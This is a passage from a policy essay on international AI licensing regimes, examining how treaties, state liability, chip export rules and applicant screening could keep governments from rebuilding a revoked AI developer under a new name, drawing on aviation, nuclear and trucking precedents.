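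If a regime revoked the license of a developer in a country with such controls, most of the team would still be within reach, and the government would already know who its most valuable members were. That could considerably shorten the time needed to rebuild. However, Bloomberg suggests that the policy may lead ambitious specialists to emigrate early in their careers, before officials take an interest in them.

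A treaty could require members to let a revoked developer's staff leave the country. Governments would probably refuse, because they would see this as help for foreign recruiters. They might accept a narrower promise to let the staff resign and join any licensed developer in the same country. Even that would give a researcher who disliked secret work a lawful way to avoid it.

### Paying people to do other work

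The most troubling objection is that a bar can help the ministry recruit. A researcher whom no licensed developer may employ still needs an income, and few employers want such specialized skills. If the only offer comes from a military institute, the regime has helped to staff the successor it was meant to prevent.

Governments faced a version of this problem when the Soviet Union collapsed and thousands of weapons researchers lost most of their income. In 1992 the United States, Japan, the European Community and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid such researchers to work on civilian projects. They could stay in their own country and keep working as scientists, so they had less reason to sell their knowledge to a government that wanted a bomb.

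AI researchers would cost much more. To take invented figures, a fund that paid 100 of them $1 million a year each would spend $100 million annually. That is large for a research grant but small compared with the cost of a frontier system. The researchers would need real projects, such as testing other developers' models for faults, and the fund would need to see them at work regularly. Otherwise a ministry could let them collect the foreign money and employ them in the evenings. Managers whose deception caused the revocation should receive nothing, because paying them would reward the deception.

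The Moscow center also depended on the host government's consent. Russia wanted it in the 1990s, when it could not pay its scientists, and left in 2015. A state determined to rebuild its AI developer would be like Russia in 2015, able to pay its own researchers and unwilling to have them do other work. Paid redirection would therefore work best for people who had already left the country, or whose government had accepted the revocation and only needed help with the consequences.

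### When AI does part of the research

All three designs assume that a developer's ability lies largely in its people. By late 2026, AI models were writing most of the code at the leading developers and doing a growing share of their research. If 30 people with such models can do the work that once took 600, a state could choose 30 competent engineers who had never worked for the revoked developer, and the count of former staff would be zero.

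China's travel controls are evidence to the contrary. In 2026, well after AI had begun to write much of this code, the government restricted more AI specialists and even their families, accepting the risk of driving talent away. It presumably still believes that these people are hard to replace. It may also be protecting what they know, since an engineer who emigrates takes knowledge of the company's plans along. Either reason would make them valuable to a successor.

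Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's training runs also suggests how much depends on good methods. People who know which methods failed can save a new laboratory months of experiments. But this advantage may not last, because a developer also keeps those results in its code and records, where an AI model can read them.

Team size will probably stop being useful evidence first, while the few people who choose the experiments and judge the results should matter for longer. A regulator should therefore give more weight to 10 former research leaders than to 200 former programmers, and should ask which AI models a new laboratory uses for its research. If one is the revoked developer's own, the laboratory is using much of the old developer's ability without hiring anyone. If the laboratory rents a licensed model from a foreign company, or downloads one that anybody may use, neither its staff nor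 its weights will link it to the old developer.

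## Licenses that bind the state

A new laboratory that shares neither staff nor weights with a developer whose license was revoked may still be backed by the same government. That government can register a new company in a day, but it cannot change its own identity that way. If a treaty made governments liable for successor companies, regulators would have less need to prove that a new company is really the old one.

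### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries for how well they oversee AI. Their plan has four steps:

1. The organization sets minimum standards together with national regulators.
2. Each country writes the standards into law. One version would have it license frontier models above a set amount of training computation (10^24 operations in their example), the companies that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data center could not rent computing power to an unlicensed company.
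3. The organization checks whether the country has these laws and can reliably enforce them.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones. They may also refuse to sell them chips.

National regulators would inspect their own companies, because countries with frontier developers fear that foreign inspectors would take technical secrets. A country without skilled inspectors could ask the organization to do the work. The organization would judge the regulator, so it would not have to decide whether company B is a continuation of company A. However, if a state backs a successor company, the regulator that should report the company works for that state.

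Trager and colleagues suggest that a country should have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Punishing another country usually takes political effort, and each government would rather leave it to the others. With the restrictions already in law, governments would have to make an effort to avoid applying them. If a large market left the arrangement, though, others might follow until little of it remained.

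The import ban would be harder to apply now than in 2023, because programmers everywhere write software with AI and few exports are free of it. Restricting chips is more practical. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes letting only countries with certified regulation import advanced chips. He notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, while each good the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

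The 2023 proposal leaves out AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, expect such systems to need a different approach. A government could therefore move a developer whose license was revoked into a military institute without risking its own certificate. Including the military would close this gap but make certification harder. Schwab and colleagues left defense out of their survey partly because governments often don't publish those rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist.

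### Three forms of liability

Certification holds a state responsible for the quality of its oversight. A treaty could instead give each state a quota of frontier licenses and reduce that quota by one whenever the regime revokes a license in that state. Or the state could guarantee that nobody will rebuild a revoked developer on its territory or under its control.

| | Certification | National quota | State guarantee |
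|---|---|---|---|
| What the regime must show | The national regulator is failing | More frontier developers are at work than the quota allows | The new laboratory continues the old developer's work |
| What the state loses | Trade with certified countries | One license for each revocation, and more if it exceeds the quota | Whatever penalty the treaty sets |
| Main weakness | One successor may not prove that the whole system is failing | States must first agree on the quotas | The dispute about who counts as a successor remains |

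The guarantee changes the least, because regulators would still need evidence about people, machines and models. However, it would place a penalty on the government itself, which would remain after a successor had closed. Without that penalty, a government loses little when a successor is closed if it can open another.

### Why a new name gains nothing under a quota

Suppose a country has a quota of three licenses, held by developers A, B and C. The regime revokes B's license, and the government moves B's researchers and machines into a new company called D.

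| What the government tries | Without a quota | With a quota |
|---|---|---|
| D applies for a license | D gets one unless the regulator proves that it continues B | The quota is now two, and A and C use both |
| C gives up its license for D | Unnecessary | C stops, so the country still has only two developers |
| D works without a license | D breaks the rules | D breaks the rules, and the state has three developers against a quota of two |

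The regulator only has to count revoked licenses. If the original quota is q and the regime has revoked r licenses, the country may have q − r frontier developers, and registering a company changes neither number. If D replaces C and then loses its license for the same fault as B, the quota falls to one.

A government could prepare for losing a license by negotiating a larger quota than it needs. With five licenses and three developers, it would still have room for D after losing one. The treaty should therefore set the new quota at one less than the number of licenses in use before the revocation. A government could also license a token laboratory and close it later to make room for D. Measuring the quota in computing power would prevent that. If A and B each have 100 units and C has 5, revoking B's license cuts the total from 205 to 105, and closing C frees only 5 units for D.

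Under either kind of quota, A could hire B's whole team and copy its weights as long as A stayed within its own share, so the regime would still need a rule about successors. Secret laboratories are also a problem, because inspectors cannot count what is in them.

Quotas would be very hard to negotiate. Countries with frontier developers would want to keep their lead, and countries without any would want room to start. A country with one licensed developer would have none after a single revocation, and so no lawful frontier work left to protect. It would need a date or condition for regaining its place under the quota.

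### What aviation regulators ban

Aviation already has country-wide penalties like this. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2005), the EU can ban a single airline or every airline certified in the same state. Officials consider whether the state's aviation authority is able and willing to enforce safety standards, cooperates when foreign officials raise concerns, and certifies airlines whose main place of business is elsewhere.

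Banning airlines one at a time would have been futile in some countries. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 474/2006* (2006), which imposed the first bans, reports that Sierra Leone had certified an airline based in Jordan, and that officials in Equatorial Guinea could not say how many aircraft were on their register. An airline banned by name could presumably have obtained another certificate from authorities like these. The Commission banned every airline certified in Sierra Leone, Equatorial Guinea, Liberia or Swaziland.

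The current *List of air carriers which are banned from operating within the Union* is also worded to cover renamed airlines. For Afghanistan, it covers "all air carriers certified by the authorities", "including" those it names. A new Afghan airline is therefore banned from the day it receives its certificate, and the EU does not have to find out who founded it.

Most airlines on the EU's ban list are there because of their country. In November 2009, the EU had banned five airlines individually and at least 228 because they came from one of 15 countries, according to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* gives a total of 154 for June 2026. Of these, 126 were banned because of poor state oversight in 16 countries, and another 22 were Russian airlines.

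The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates foreign aviation authorities rather than airlines. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024) explains that airlines from a Category 1 country may fly to the United States with their own aircraft and crews. Category 2 means the country's authority does not meet international standards. Two thirds of the authorities fell short in the first assessments, in the early 1990s. The FAA's list of ratings, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), puts Bangladesh in Category 2. It gives the same rating to the authority that six Eastern Caribbean countries share, so one weak regulator can hold back the airlines of all six.

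These penalties shut airlines out of a foreign market but let them keep flying at home. Losing that market is serious for an airline that wants passengers from Paris or New York. A laboratory building models for its own defense ministry would lose little from a similar ban, so an AI regime would have to restrict something the state needs from abroad, such as chips.

### Nuclear safeguards on a plant or on a country

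The International Atomic Energy Agency has agreements of both kinds. In India, Pakistan and Israel, its safeguards cover particular facilities, equipment or materials, so any of the three can build another reactor that inspectors have no right to enter. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in peaceful use on their territory or under their control anywhere. If such a country moves its uranium to a new institute with a new name, it must still declare the uranium.

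A license for one data center resembles the narrower safeguards agreements, and liability for the whole state resembles the comprehensive ones. A state-wide duty does not help inspectors find hidden sites. Iraq had comprehensive safeguards, but inspectors found its secret nuclear sites only after the 1991 Gulf War. The duty did make those sites a violation by Iraq, whichever office ran them, as it later did with Iran's undeclared work.

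Trager and colleagues doubt that the nuclear inspection model would work well for AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors verify declarations only from countries without nuclear weapons, while an AI regime would have to bind the strongest powers first. Violations go to the UN Security Council, whose process is slow and highly political. A regime that relied on the Council could not penalize a permanent member, which could veto the decision.

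### A chip rule based on the parent's country

American export controls already contain a rule that a Chinese company cannot escape by registering a subsidiary abroad. The rule appears in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on May 31. Exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to a company outside the United States if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. According to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), the rule also covers servers and other products containing the chips. Exporters therefore still need a license to send these items to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary if the company renames it or replaces it with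 a new one.

Tom's Hardware described the guidance as closing a loophole, and cited a South China Morning Post source who guessed that Chinese companies had legally obtained hundreds of thousands of servers through foreign subsidiaries. BIS, however, says the guidance confirms a requirement it introduced in November 2023. It moved that requirement into a broader rule in January 2025, then announced four months later that it would not enforce the broader rule. Exporters then asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS could have prevented the confusion by saying in 2025 that it did. Data centers that already had the chips may keep using them for now if they otherwise follow the rules.

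The guidance does not cover sales inside the United States, so it would not stop Aivres, the California server maker with links to Inspur, from buying chips there. It also does not cover a Malaysian-owned data center that rents its machines to a Chinese customer. A January rule from BIS (2026) requires applicants for certain chip licenses to list remote users whose ultimate parent is in China or one of several other countries. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 that month to extend export controls to remote access in general, but the bill still needed Senate approval in September, Asia Times reported.

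The rule is a useful model for tracing buyers, but it does not hold a state liable. It applies equally to a Chinese company that has evaded restrictions and to one that has always obeyed them, and China's government cannot get it lifted by closing a successor. An AI regime should relax its restrictions when a state complies with the treaty, or the state will have no reason to comply.

### When a laboratory's conduct is the state's own

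Lawyers for a state accused of rebuilding a developer would probably argue that the new laboratory acted on its own. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out international law's general rules for such cases in its 2001 articles on state responsibility.

Under article 4, the conduct of a state's organs, such as a ministry or an army research institute, counts as conduct of the state. Article 5 adds bodies that are not organs but have legal power to exercise government authority, when they are using that power. A state-owned AI company would seldom qualify under article 5, because training a model is ordinary commercial work. Article 8 covers people or groups who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

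Article 8 would matter most for a new company, and it is hard to satisfy. State ownership is not enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had financed, trained and equipped rebels in Nicaragua, but that this support did not make everything the rebels did an act of the United States. A ministry that gave a laboratory money and chips could make the same argument about the laboratory's training runs.

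The court did hold the United States responsible for its own support of the rebels. A license treaty could use that distinction by forbidding the support itself. If the treaty bars a state from giving a successor money, buildings, chips or staff, the regulator can prove a violation from a budget or a lease without showing who gave the orders. A further duty to stop successors that the state merely tolerates would cover those funded by private backers.

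### Why the state should be liable

The argument for state liability assumes that a successor large enough for frontier work needs the state's help, or at least its tolerance, and that the state can prevent one from forming. If both are true, the state should pay when a successor appears.

The claim about size is convincing for the largest training runs. In the earlier example, a run of 10^26 operations took about 32,000 chips for 90 days, and a government would know about a site that big. But a run of 10^24 operations, the threshold in the 2023 proposal, would take only about 320 of those chips for the same time. Some proposals set the threshold much lower. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes one with a threshold of 10^21 operations, which a single chip would reach in a month, and no government can be expected to notice a single chip.

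A state should be automatically liable only for work well above the level at which a developer needs a license. Even that boundary will move as training methods improve. Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on more computing power, and concedes that big algorithmic improvements would make his proposals much less compelling. This is already a practical concern because Anthropic has done training runs below 10^26 operations.

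A successor may also get help from another country, as INF Tech did when it used chips in Jakarta. The host government may not know what a tenant is training. It would be unfair to penalize Indonesia as if it had rebuilt the developer, but it could reasonably be required to make data centers ask large customers to identify themselves.

Whether a state can prevent a successor depends on its relationship to the laboratory. A ministry can stop funding a laboratory it supports. Strong governments can also stop private companies quickly. A single letter from the American government led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. Other governments have less capacity, like Equatorial Guinea's, whose aviation authority could not count its aircraft. Trager and colleagues would let such countries ask the international organization to monitor companies for them, and a government that refused this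 help would have a much weaker excuse for failing to prevent a successor.

No government can prevent every copy of the weights from leaving a building. The treaty should hold a state fully liable for successors it owns, funds or directs. For private successors, the state's liability should depend on what officials knew and how quickly they acted.

Both premises could be true without justifying a severe penalty. Chip suppliers and cloud companies can also prevent a successor, so they should share the duty. The state differs from them because it gains from the successor's work and decides whether there will be another. But liability is worthwhile only if it changes that decision. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their intended economic and social effects. That supports tying liability to the chip trade, although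 the governments most willing to rebuild may also be the most willing to accept the penalty.

### Innocent developers in the same country

A country-wide penalty harms companies that had nothing to do with the successor. The EU banned all Kyrgyz airlines in October 2006 and lifted the ban only in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). A Kyrgyz airline founded in 2016 would have spent its first ten years under a ban imposed before it existed. The European Commission says countries under scrutiny tend to improve their oversight, and Kyrgyzstan did, but very slowly. An AI developer shut out for even two years might never catch up.

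A company may stay banned even if it performs well. EU experts visited two Armenian airlines in September 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2476* (2025) reports that maintenance at both was satisfactory, though their flight documents had errors. All Armenian airlines stayed on the EU's list of banned airlines because the national authority had not corrected its own faults. The authority said it had resolved 31 of the experts' 58 observations, but the Commission could not confirm this.

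The ban is still defensible as a safety measure, because an airline's certificate means little if the authority that issued it is unreliable. Similarly, if a government has hidden one AI laboratory, regulators have reason to doubt its reports about the others and are justified in sending outside inspectors. If those inspectors find that another developer is following the rules, closing it anyway would punish it for its government's conduct.

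Aviation officials have treated some airlines separately. In 2006 the Commission banned Ariana Afghan Airlines but exempted one of its aircraft, which was registered in France and under French supervision. It banned all Angolan airlines in November 2008, but let the national carrier, TAAG, resume some flights the next July and lifted the remaining restrictions in 2019. A private AI developer could likewise keep its license if it accepted inspectors from outside the country.

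Such exemptions need continuing checks. In April 2025 an EU audit of TAAG, the Angolan airline, found 15 faults that together amounted to a serious breach. It also found Angola's supervision incomplete. EU officials began to suspend the airline's permission but stopped in June after accepting its plan to correct the faults.

Separate treatment would also help detect secret successors. Engineers at a licensed company may be among the first to hear about one, because former colleagues work for it. If their own employer could lose its license as a result of their report, they would have a strong reason to keep quiet. A developer that reports a successor should therefore be exempt from any penalty that follows.

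### States that leave or never join

Governments may refuse to join if they could lose an entire industry over one company's misconduct. Members may also leave after a revocation. They are most likely to leave if the regime withdraws a state's certificate at the first violation, because the state would then face the same restrictions as a non-member and lose nothing more by leaving. A member that has broken the rules should always be better off staying and correcting the violation than leaving.

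Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could begin and admit others later. Its members would trust one another more and could agree on stricter rules. But if China or the United States stayed out, at least one of the two largest sources of frontier models would be free to rebuild whatever it liked. Both countries also have their own chip industries, so a chip ban would put less pressure on them.

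### Penalties that members are willing to impose

Members may also hesitate to impose a severe penalty because it harms their own exporters and invites retaliation. During trade talks, the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, a much milder measure than cutting off a whole country, only six weeks after it took effect.

Suppose a state gains 15 units of value from rebuilding a developer. It would lose 100 units if members withdrew its certificate, but it sees only a one in ten chance that they would go that far, so its expected loss is 10 and it gains by rebuilding. If the penalty were instead a smaller computing quota, with a loss of 30 units and a two in three chance of being imposed, the expected loss would be 20 and the state would do better to obey. Real governments do not calculate so neatly, but a smaller penalty they expect to face should influence them more than a larger one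 they doubt members will impose.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, already puts countries with weak controls on either a grey or a black list. An AI regime could use more steps:

| What has happened | What follows |
|---|---|
| The state cannot account for a revoked developer's senior staff, chips or weights | Outside inspections and no new frontier licenses |
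| The regime finds a successor | The state has 30 days to close it |
| The successor is still working, or another appears | A smaller computing quota and no chip sales to state-owned buyers |
| The state refuses inspections or keeps rebuilding | Loss of certification, except for private developers under outside inspection |

Members would be more likely to apply these consequences if they wrote them into national law beforehand, as Trager and colleagues suggest for trade restrictions. Governments would then argue about whether a successor exists rather than about what to do. To keep that argument short, the regime could adopt a procedure like the EU's for dangerous airlines, under which the Commission can ban an airline provisionally but must take the case to a committee within 10 working days.

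The first two steps rely on duties to disclose and to dissolve. Within 30 days of a revocation, the state would declare where the developer's senior researchers had gone, who now had its chips and where any copies of its weights were. Inspectors could use an honest declaration to decide where to look. If they later found 40 of those researchers in an institute the state had not mentioned, the false declaration would be a violation even while lawyers disputed whether the institute was a successor.

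To dissolve a successor, the state would have to stop the training, end the funding and reassign the staff to separate laboratories. Renaming it would not be enough. Inspectors could confirm most of these changes within weeks. If the state used a hidden copy of the weights to start again, it would move to the next step in the table, so each new successor would bring heavier consequences than the last.

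## Screening new applicants for a revoked developer

A successor that wants paying customers or foreign chips may need a license of its own. Its application gives the regulator the best chance to stop it, because the forbidden work has not started and the applicant has to answer questions. American trucking regulators face the same problem on a much larger scale. Some companies they shut down for safety violations register again under new names, and officials call these chameleon or reincarnated carriers.

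### Trucking companies that come back

In August 2008 a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 passengers. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) had ordered the operator off the road two months earlier, but the company had kept operating under a new identity. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) that at the time of the crash a banned company could apply online with its old address, phone number and officers, and FMCSA had no process for detecting this. Some new companies made little effort to hide their connection to the old ones. In California, GAO found a banned bus company's brochures and business cards on its likely successor's counter.

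After the crash, FMCSA began checking every application from bus companies and household movers, which made up 2 percent of new applicants in 2010. By May 2011 it had checked 5,777 applications and rejected 1,408. Another 594 applicants withdrew, and 527 movers switched their applications to freight, which the agency did not check. Officials believed some had switched to avoid the check. If an AI regime screened commercial developers and exempted military ones, some applicants would probably switch in the same way.

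GAO designed a computer screen that could cover the freight companies too. It compared each new applicant with every carrier registered since 1974 and gave each pair a score:

Score = (company name × officer's name) + 2 (Social Security number) + 2 (employer number) + 2 (Dun & Bradstreet number) + phone + 0.5 (address)

Each item scores 1 if the two companies match on it and 0 if they don't. The Dun & Bradstreet number identifies a business location. A shared company name counts only if an officer's name matches too, because unrelated companies often pick the same name. Addresses get little weight because about 10 million pairs shared an address, while only 201 pairs shared a Social Security number.

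The screen flagged an applicant if the score reached about 1.5 and the older company had a motive to disappear, such as a fine, a severe crash, a shutdown order or a bankruptcy. One applicant in 2009 had the same name, officer and phone number as a company that had been in a crash and been shut down, which gives a score of 2. Another applicant matched an older company on six items, but the screen did not flag it because the older company had no motive to disappear.

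The number of flagged applicants rose from 759 in 2005 to 1,136 in 2010. Over the six years, they made up 1.7 percent of about 326,000 applicants. Of those flagged, 18 percent later had a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 6 percent of the others. The gap may partly reflect how much each group drove, because GAO's figures include applicants that never operated, while a reopened company with trucks and customers would drive many miles.

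GAO did not investigate whether the flagged companies were chameleons, but its figures allow a rough estimate of how many were not. In 2009, 0.58 percent of older companies with a motive matched a new applicant, compared with 0.23 percent of those without one. If the lower rate shows how often companies match for ordinary reasons, about 470 of the 1,198 matches with a motive, or four in ten, were innocent. The innocent share could well be higher, since someone whose company goes bankrupt may honestly start another.

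### The rule on reincarnated carriers

FMCSA also had trouble proving its cases. A 2010 decision left it unclear whether state or federal law defined a successor. Officials in the agency's southern region told GAO that cases that had taken three to six weeks now took six to twelve months. Florida's test required the same people to run both companies, so an owner could get around it by naming a spouse as the new officer. New York's test was hard to meet if the two companies had operated at the same time.

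In April 2012 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) adopted one national standard for identifying reincarnated carriers. *§386.73 Operations out of service and record consolidation proceedings (reincarnated carriers)* (2024) defines a carrier as reincarnated when it has "substantial continuity" with an older carrier and simply carries on its business. American courts usually treat these as two separate tests. The rule lists 13 factors, including owners, managers, drivers, vehicles, insurance, customers and the price paid for any assets. Under a related rule, FMCSA can also treat two carriers as affiliates if they belong to the same family, which covers a new carrier owned by a spouse.

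The agency can shut the new carrier down or merge its safety record with the old carrier's. To do either, it must find that someone used the new identity to avoid an order, a penalty or a bad record. An AI regime should borrow the agency's factors but leave out this requirement, because a defense ministry's motives are much harder to prove than a trucking company's.

FMCSA built a prototype of the computerized screening system in 2013. FMCSA's *The Implementation of a Risk-Based Vetting Methodology to Identify Chameleon Carriers* (2013) notes that new applicants often have no Dun & Bradstreet number yet, so one of the strongest items in the score may be missing when officials need it. According to GAO, the agency has screened all new applicants since February 2016.

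The problem has continued anyway. On May 19, 2026, the government opened a new registration system called Motus. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026) reports several thousand suspicious registrations tied to fraudulent carriers. Applicants used to need only an email address, a name and a physical address. They must now show government identification, scan their faces and pass an outside check that the business exists. It is too early to judge the results, though Wolfe's *What to expect from trucking regulations over the next 6 months* (2026) called the rollout rocky.

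Members of Congress have also proposed two bills. The SAFE Act would have FMCSA study how common chameleon carriers are and test an automated tool for finding them, according to Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's *Lawmakers attempt to show chameleon carriers’ true colors*. The REVOKE Act would let the transportation secretary inactivate certain registration numbers immediately, according to FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026).

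A face scan identifies the applicant but not whom that person acts for, so the director of a ministry's new AI laboratory would pass it easily.

### Invented companies that got real licenses

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees licenses for radioactive materials, and investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) have tested the system at least three times by posing as buyers. The Los Angeles Times article *Dirty-bomb material bought in GAO sting* reports that in 2007 they obtained a license that let an invented company buy up to five construction gauges containing small amounts of cesium and americium. According to GAO, the NRC then issued new criteria to help examiners decide when they had to visit an applicant or meet its staff.

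For a second test, published in 2016, GAO invented three companies and leased an empty space for each. One of them got a license. The investigators altered it and placed orders with two suppliers, which could have given them twice the permitted amount, according to White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC. Three attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a company with no business could still get a license nine years after the first test.

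A regulator would learn even less from visiting a successor AI laboratory, because it would have real researchers and machines. The examiner would need to find out where both came from.

In the third test, the investigators used shell companies and forged licenses, instead of applying for a license, to try to buy small amounts of highly radioactive material from American suppliers. They succeeded twice, according to Physics Today's *Government sting acquires dirty bomb materials* (2022). GAO had warned in 2016 that the NRC did not specifically require sellers to confirm lower-risk licenses with the authority that issued them. After the third test, the NRC reminded licensees to verify a buyer's license before transferring any material and began changing its rules.

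Chip suppliers and cloud companies should therefore confirm a large customer's license directly with the AI regulator, rather than rely on a document from the customer. This would be practical because there are few such suppliers and customers. It would not work against a state that makes its own chips or already has enough. If that state's successor never applies, the regulator has to depend on inspections, the state's own declarations, reports from former colleagues and the kinds of public clues journalists have used against sanctioned companies. Inspectors at a military laboratory would seldom be as lucky as the trucking inspectors who caught some chameleons after noticing another company's name under fresh paint or, in Florida, a cardboard sign written in marker.

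### What a flag is worth

If successors are rare, most of the applicants flagged by even a fairly accurate screen will be innocent. In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants, 5 of them successors, a screen that catches 80 percent of successors and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest would flag 4 successors and about 10 innocent applicants.

| | Successors | Other applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
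| Flagged | 4 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The screen flags 13 or 14 applicants, and only 4 are successors. A regulator that refused everyone it flagged would be wrong about 70 percent of the time, so a flag should lead to an inquiry rather than an automatic refusal. If the leading country has five or ten frontier developers, there will not be thousands of applications, so the workload would be manageable. FMCSA's six specialists checked about 175 applicants a month.

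The same screen is much more reliable where successors are common. If only ten applicants come from the state that backed the revoked developer, and five are successors, the screen would flag an average of four successors and half an innocent applicant, so nearly nine flags in ten would be correct. A match therefore deserves more weight when it involves the same government, though nobody can know the true proportion of successors in advance.

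Matches alone would be a poor guide, because AI companies reorganize often. Google merged its Brain team with DeepMind in 2023. In 2025, xAI took over the social network X, which Elon Musk also controlled, and later that year OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. An investigator comparing staff, machines and owners before and after each change would have found many matches. None of these companies was escaping a revoked license, since no such license existed. They had ordinary reasons, such as pooling researchers or raising money, so they would not have met GAO's requirement of a motive.

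FMCSA objected that that requirement would miss carriers that change identity before officials have recorded any violations. A state could found a second laboratory while the first was under investigation, as Turkish politicians founded new parties while the courts were still trying the old ones. The regulator should therefore assume a motive from the day it opens a case against a developer, rather than waiting until it revokes the license.

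### How long a rebuilt developer can work

Screening helps by shortening the detection lag, L. If the state needs R months to rebuild after each restriction, every round lasts R + L months and the successor works for L of them:

Share of time at work = L / (R + L)

This assumes that R and L stay the same in every round, that the restriction stops the work, and that the state never gives up. It also assumes that the state starts rebuilding only after it loses the previous successor. If it starts preparing the next one as soon as the current one opens, a round lasts as long as the larger of R and L, and the share becomes L divided by that length.

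| Rebuild time | Detection lag | State rebuilds after each closure | State prepares the next successor in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 36 months | 86% | 100% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 33% | 50% |
| 12 months | 3 months | 20% | 25% |

With a lag of 36 months, the revocation achieves very little. Cutting the lag to three months makes the largest difference, and doubling the rebuild time then helps further. Only the ratio of the two matters, so halving the lag helps a regulator as much as doubling the rebuild time. Halving the lag is probably easier, because the lag depends partly on the regulator's own procedures.

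What the license binds affects both numbers.

| What the license binds | Rebuild time | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Barely changes | Long, because someone must prove succession |
| Data centers and chips | Longer, unless the state has another suitable site | Short if the successor reuses them |
| Model weights | Longer if the successor has to train again | Shorter if inspectors can test its model |
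| People | Longer if the research leaders cannot take part | Shorter if regulators can compare staff lists |
| The state | Barely changes | Shorter if the state must declare where everything went |

Preparing in advance would be hardest if a rule covered data centers, because the state would have to pay for a second one and leave it idle.

### From disclosure to a decision

A combined procedure would begin by requiring every applicant for a frontier license to state who owns, funds and directs it, where its senior researchers worked in the past three years, whose machines it will use, and which model it is starting from. This would be in addition to the state's own declaration after a revocation. The applicant would also deposit its weights with the regulator when it had any. The regulator could refuse the license over a serious false answer, even without proving succession.

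The regulator would compare these answers with its records of the revoked developer and investigate any match. If the investigation confirmed one of the following facts, the regulator would presume that the applicant was a successor:

- its model descends from one of the developer's unpublished models, as shown by a test of the weights
- it plans to do frontier work in the developer's old data center or on a large share of its chips
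- several of the developer's research leaders hold similar jobs there
- the government that controlled the developer also controls the applicant, which began or greatly expanded its frontier work after the case opened

A smaller overlap, such as former staff reaching a FINRA-style threshold of 20 percent, would only bring closer inspection.

The applicant could rebut the presumption with evidence, and would have to show only that it was more likely than not a separate developer. A ministry's new laboratory might show training records that began from random weights, invoices for new machines, and a research team hired from universities. An applicant that had hired three research leaders might show that they now worked on medical software.

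The applicant should have to rebut the presumption because it holds the evidence, and the regulator may have no other way to see it. This is true even though proving a negative can be hard and a government may have honest reasons to keep laboratory records secret. American trucking regulators can require a bus company or mover to supply whatever they need before it gets permission to operate, but afterward they have to gather the evidence and prove the case themselves. An AI regulator should likewise bear the burden of proof once it has granted a license, unless the developer got the license by lying. To keep rival governments from abusing the presumption, the regulator should publish which fact triggered it and give the applicant the evidence, leaving out only what would expose a confidential source.

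An applicant that rebuts the presumption could still receive a license on probation. New trucking companies are treated similarly, with a safety audit within 18 months of starting to operate. That wait is much too long for AI, because a laboratory could train several models before the first visit. A probationary license might last a year, limit the size of training runs, and require an inspection before each large one. If inspectors found no problems, it would automatically become an ordinary license. The nine or ten innocent applicants in the screening example would lose some time and privacy but could still work.

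Appeals need a deadline and a rule on whether the laboratory may keep working in the meantime. A trucking order takes effect on the 21st day unless the carrier asks for a review within 15 days. The request normally suspends the order, and a decision is due about 75 days after officials serve the order. If a successor laboratory could work through an appeal of that length, a three-month lag would grow to five and a half months. If rebuilding takes six months, it could then work 48 percent of the time instead of 33 percent, so only an established laboratory should keep working during an appeal. Judges from outside the regulator should hear the case, and the laboratory should receive compensation if it wins.

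### A lawful way back

A developer with no hope of recovering its license has more reason to return under a new identity. Trucking officials similarly wanted fines high enough to deter violations, but worried that carriers would re-register under new identities to avoid very high ones.

The trucking rule keeps appeals separate from requests to return. A carrier can appeal only on the ground that the order contained an error. A carrier that accepts the order and has corrected the fault can petition FMCSA to rescind it, and the agency must answer within 60 days. A chameleon carrier can also admit that it is one, pay its penalties and comply with the rules. According to GAO, FMCSA can then merge the two safety records without a full legal process.

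An AI revocation could work the same way. The order would state the fault, the evidence needed to show that the developer had corrected it, and the earliest date for a new application. Outside inspectors would check the changes, and the developer would return on probation under its old registration number, with its record intact. A successor that admitted its origin could also use this procedure once it had stopped work and handed over its weights.

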